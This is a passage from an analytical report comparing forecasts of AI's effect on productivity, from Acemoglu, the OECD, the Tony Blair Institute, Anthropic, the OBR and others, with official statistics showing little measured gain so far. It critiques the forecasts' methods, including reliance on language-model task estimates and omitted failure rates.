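The OECD's top figure is almost 19 times Acemoglu's. Inflated time savings alone can't explain the gap, because even the maximum possible saving of 100% would raise the result of Acemoglu's formula less than fourfold. Most of the gap seems to come from assumptions about how many tasks AI can help with and how quickly firms adopt it.

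BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* includes adoption as an explicit input. It covers the UK from 2026 to 2036 and aggregates its results much as the OECD does. BCG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, multiplies the uplift for each worker by the share of tasks exposed and by the rise in the share of firms using AI. If the uplift in a sector is 20%, half the tasks are exposed and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the gain is 4%. If adoption rises by only 10 points, the gain is 1%, even though the evidence on time savings is the same.

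#### Estimates made by an AI model

Other forecasters had no trial data and relied on a language model. The Tony Blair Institute's *The potential impact of AI on the public sector workforce* estimated in 2024, without timing any public servants, that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public sector tasks and save a fifth of staff time. The researchers used O*NET, an American database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations, according to PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial*. Their findings rest largely on GPT-4's judgements about the tasks, according to 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*. The Ada Lovelace Institute has warned about this circular method.

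If the tasks take about equal time, cutting total time by a fifth through savings on two-fifths of the tasks means halving the time each of those tasks takes. None of the randomised trials of police, clinical or legal work described earlier found a cut that large, and those trials timed only some of what public servants do.

Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reports even larger money figures from the launch: annual savings of £10 billion by the end of that parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next. About 1.15 million jobs would be lost over two decades. The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle, which sells software to governments. The donations don't show that he influenced the study, but they are a reason to examine its method, which is weak regardless of the funding.

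The most detailed estimate of this kind is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which had the company's model, Claude, estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would take with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI and that using AI saved about 80% of that time. Using the standard formula, Anthropic calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade, around 25 times Acemoglu's figure.

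Anthropic acknowledged that the estimate probably overstates the gain somewhat because it leaves out work people do after closing the conversation, such as checking and correcting.

Anthropic had also left out failed tasks, and it cut its estimate by about half after counting them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Among tasks sent through Anthropic's programming interface, Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of those under an hour and about 45% of those over five hours. Success fell much more slowly with task length in ordinary chats, where people can correct Claude as they go.

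It is easy to see how failures could have such a large effect. Suppose a job takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 with Claude, a saving of 80%. If Claude fails four times in ten, the user has spent 18 minutes for nothing in those cases and still has to do the job by hand. The average time is then:

18 + 0.4 × 90 = 54 minutes

The saving drops by half, from 72 minutes to 36. Anthropic may have made its adjustment differently, but any forecast that leaves out failures will similarly overstate the saving.

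#### Diaries and surveys

*Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025) describes a study by the Alan Turing Institute, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the Department for Transport. The study used a survey in which public servants recorded how they spent their time, which is much better evidence about British public servants than an American job database. The share of time that generative AI could support ranged from 33% in healthcare to 49% in education.

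The 41% is an estimate of exposure, the first factor in the formula, and does not include any time saving. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of the working week that AI would free. If AI cut the time spent on all the exposed activities by 27%, it would free about 11% of the week. At the 6% saving that the council office measured, it would free about 2.5%.

Google's *AI could be the key* presents research that Google Cloud commissioned from the consultancy Public First. Public First surveyed 415 public sector workers and forecast savings of up to £38 billion a year by 2030. Few of those workers could have known how long their work would take with tools they had not yet used.

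| Forecast | Source of the time saving | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Two published studies | 0.7% in total over ten years | University economist |
| OECD | Published trials | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Body funded by governments |
| Tony Blair Institute | GPT-4's judgement | A fifth of public sector time | Think tank with a large donor from the software industry |
| Anthropic | Claude's estimates | 1.8 points a year, later about half | Vendor |
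| Alan Turing Institute | None, only exposure | 41% of public sector time affected | Research body with two government partners |
| Google | Survey of 415 workers | Up to £38 billion a year by 2030 | Consultancy paid by a vendor |

Of the six forecasts, only Anthropic's and Google's are vendor claims. There is no sign that any of the six used the customer figures that Axon or Microsoft publish, so the 82% figure for police reports has probably never reached a national forecast. The public sector forecasts are more worrying. The Blair institute forecasts £10 billion for about 2029 and Google forecasts nearly four times that for 2030, but neither figure comes from timed work.

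### What official forecasters assume

Official forecasts matter most because governments use them to set taxes and spending. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (November 2025) lowered the forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 1.0%. The 1.0% includes an AI effect that rises to about 0.2 percentage points by the end of the five-year forecast. That effect matches the IMF's figure and is half the OECD's lowest. The OBR expected AI to add less to growth over those five years than computers and the internet did before 2008.

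The OBR was more hopeful about later years. It thought AI could add up to 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025).

In October 2026 the OBR kept its forecast that underlying TFP growth would reach 0.8% a year in 2030, which suggests it had not changed its mind about AI. It raised its forecast for the level of productivity slightly, mainly because businesses had invested more than it expected.

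The OBR calculates that government borrowing could be £40 billion higher if productivity growth turned out half a percentage point lower than forecast. In proportion, losing the 0.2 points that the forecast attributes to AI would add about £16 billion, slightly more than the government's £15 billion margin against its main budget rule in 2029-30. The £16 billion is probably too high for that year because the AI effect builds up slowly, but the comparison shows why a chancellor would welcome an optimistic assumption about AI, and why it helps that the OBR makes the forecast independently.

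In January, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, said the adoption of generative AI would help support growth in 2027 and 2028 (CBO, 2026). The summary of its ten-year outlook, published a month later, also mentions faster productivity growth as more people use AI, but gives no figure for the effect (CBO, 2026). Philip Luck, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objects that CBO is counting a gain that nobody has yet measured. According to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese account of his analysis, each 0.1-point change in productivity growth changes the US deficit by about $300 billion over ten years.

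This objection is a little unfair to CBO, which has to assume something about AI in a ten-year forecast. Assuming no effect would also be a guess.

### Saved time that the statistics can't record

Even if a forecast of savings in public services is correct, the savings may never show up in the data for about a third of services, because statisticians set the output of those services equal to their inputs.

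Suppose an immigration office costs £100 million a year and AI saves it a tenth of its work. If the office keeps all its staff and decides more cases, its measured output stays at £100 million. If it cuts its budget by £10 million and decides the same number of cases, taxpayers save that amount, but the office's measured output falls to £90 million and GDP is £10 million lower. Measured productivity growth is zero in both cases.

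Public services make up roughly a fifth of the British economy, so this affects around 7% of GDP. That is too little to hide a large economy-wide gain, but it would completely hide a gain in defence or immigration.

In the OBR's figures, output per worker in public administration and defence grew by 1.5% a year between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, compared with 3.2% in the period before. Departments were buying Copilot licences in large numbers during the slowdown. Neither slower nor faster growth in this measure is evidence of whether Copilot worked, because much of the output is simply what departments spend.

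Health is easier to interpret because statisticians count treatments. Output per worker in health grew by 1.5% a year after falling by 0.5% a year, but hospitals were still recovering from the pandemic, and the figures don't separate that recovery from the effect of AI scribes. In education, output per worker fell by 1.7% a year.

### Why the forecasts could be too low

Forecasts can also underestimate time savings when they rely on studies of older tools. The two studies behind Acemoglu's 27% tested tools from 2023 or earlier, and METR's pilot with an older and a newer Claude model suggests that such results can quickly go out of date.

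*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* draws on experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with language models, and projects how the gains will change as models grow. It replaces Acemoglu's 27% with a projected gain of 175.1%. Multiplied by 19.9% of tasks and the 57% labour share, that gain implies that the economy would be about 20% more productive in ten years.

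The 20% figure is 28 times Acemoglu's result, though the saving used to calculate it is only six and a half times larger than his. The rest of the difference comes from dropping his assumption that firms will automate just 23% of the exposed tasks. Restoring that assumption reduces the 20% to 4.6%.

The units also don't match. A 175% gain is an increase in output per hour, equivalent to a 64% cut in time. The formula calls for a cost saving, so 64% is the closer match, which gives a result of about 1.7%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the formula is an approximation that works best for small savings. A much better tool would therefore plausibly raise Acemoglu's forecast to between two and four times its original size, which is a substantial correction but still far below 20%.

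The 23% figure may also be out of date. It came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for custom systems, while anyone can use a chatbot for a small fee. If firms found it worthwhile to automate all the exposed tasks, the original 27% saving would give a gain of 3.1%.

The formula adds up savings on today's tasks, so it leaves out discoveries that create new ones. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, argues that Acemoglu set aside the most important channel, AI's effect on research. It argues that the rate of productivity growth could double if more fields of science could advance by using more computing power. This argument is stronger now than it was in 2024, because AI does far more research, but the effect of that research on growth is much harder to estimate than time saved on letters.

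Reorganisation is the part most relevant to public services. Most trials give a tool to people who otherwise work as before, so they measure what the tool adds to the old process. When officials used Consult to sort consultation responses, they no longer had to read most of them individually, which saved far more time than faster reading would have. A trial that gave each reader an AI summary would not have measured this saving.

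Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard and former adviser to President Obama, expects American labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026) reports his view that firms now fall into three groups. Some are temporarily less productive because they pay people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it so far. Most have not used it on any scale. Perhaps a tenth have found out how to use it and gained a lot. If the other groups catch up, forecasts based on today's average will be too low. A government department that has just bought thousands of licences may well be in the first group.

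### What the records show so far

According to Luck, US labour productivity grew by 2.4% a year after 2022, up from 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019. He tested in three ways whether AI explains the increase, as some commentators claim, and the explanation failed each time.

He first split the growth into its sources and found that slower growth in hours worked accounted for the whole improvement. He then looked at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how hard firms are working their staff and machines. It rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by 2.5%. Finally, he compared industries and found that the ones that sped up had kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later let them go. None of six measures of AI exposure made a significant difference.

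One year of adjusted TFP is noisy, and statisticians often revise it. But Federal Reserve Board staff reached a similar view by midsummer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effect on total productivity appeared small so far, and that the recent improvement probably had causes older than generative AI. They also found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, which limits how large an effect could appear in any national figure.

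Furman is more positive and thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to labour productivity in total since 2019. If he is right, the United States has already had most of the gain that Acemoglu's inputs predict for a decade, although labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that by his own calculation TFP had fallen in 2026.

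British figures are no clearer on whether AI is raising productivity. In September 2026, 30% of businesses told the ONS that they used at least one type of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, up from 1.3% a year in the previous period. This fits with AI helping the firms that make and use it most. But output per worker also recovered in hotels and restaurants, which have much less use for AI, from a fall of 3.3% a year to a rise of 3.2%, and the OBR decided to keep monitoring the evidence.

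Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers and office clerks, in late 2023 and late 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users estimated that they saved about 3% of their working time, or 13 minutes a day in a 37-hour week. But the researchers found no significant effect on recorded pay or hours in any of the occupations, and their estimates ruled out effects larger than 1%.

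The chatbots may still have saved time. The Danish records cover pay and hours, not output, so they would not show whether teachers prepared lessons faster and used the time for marking. The surveys also predate most of the tools now in use. But the records do contradict any forecast in which time savings quickly reduce the wage bill. A public employer that had budgeted for 3% fewer paid hours would have missed that target.

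National statistics may not show for years whether AI is raising productivity, because revisions to them are larger than the effect forecasters are looking for. In September 2026 the ONS published new estimates of hours worked, which it planned to make official in November. They put growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 at 1.0% a year, up from 0.4%. The revision is three times the effect that the OBR expects from AI by the end of the decade. It comes largely from a new way of measuring annual leave, and output per worker hardly changed.
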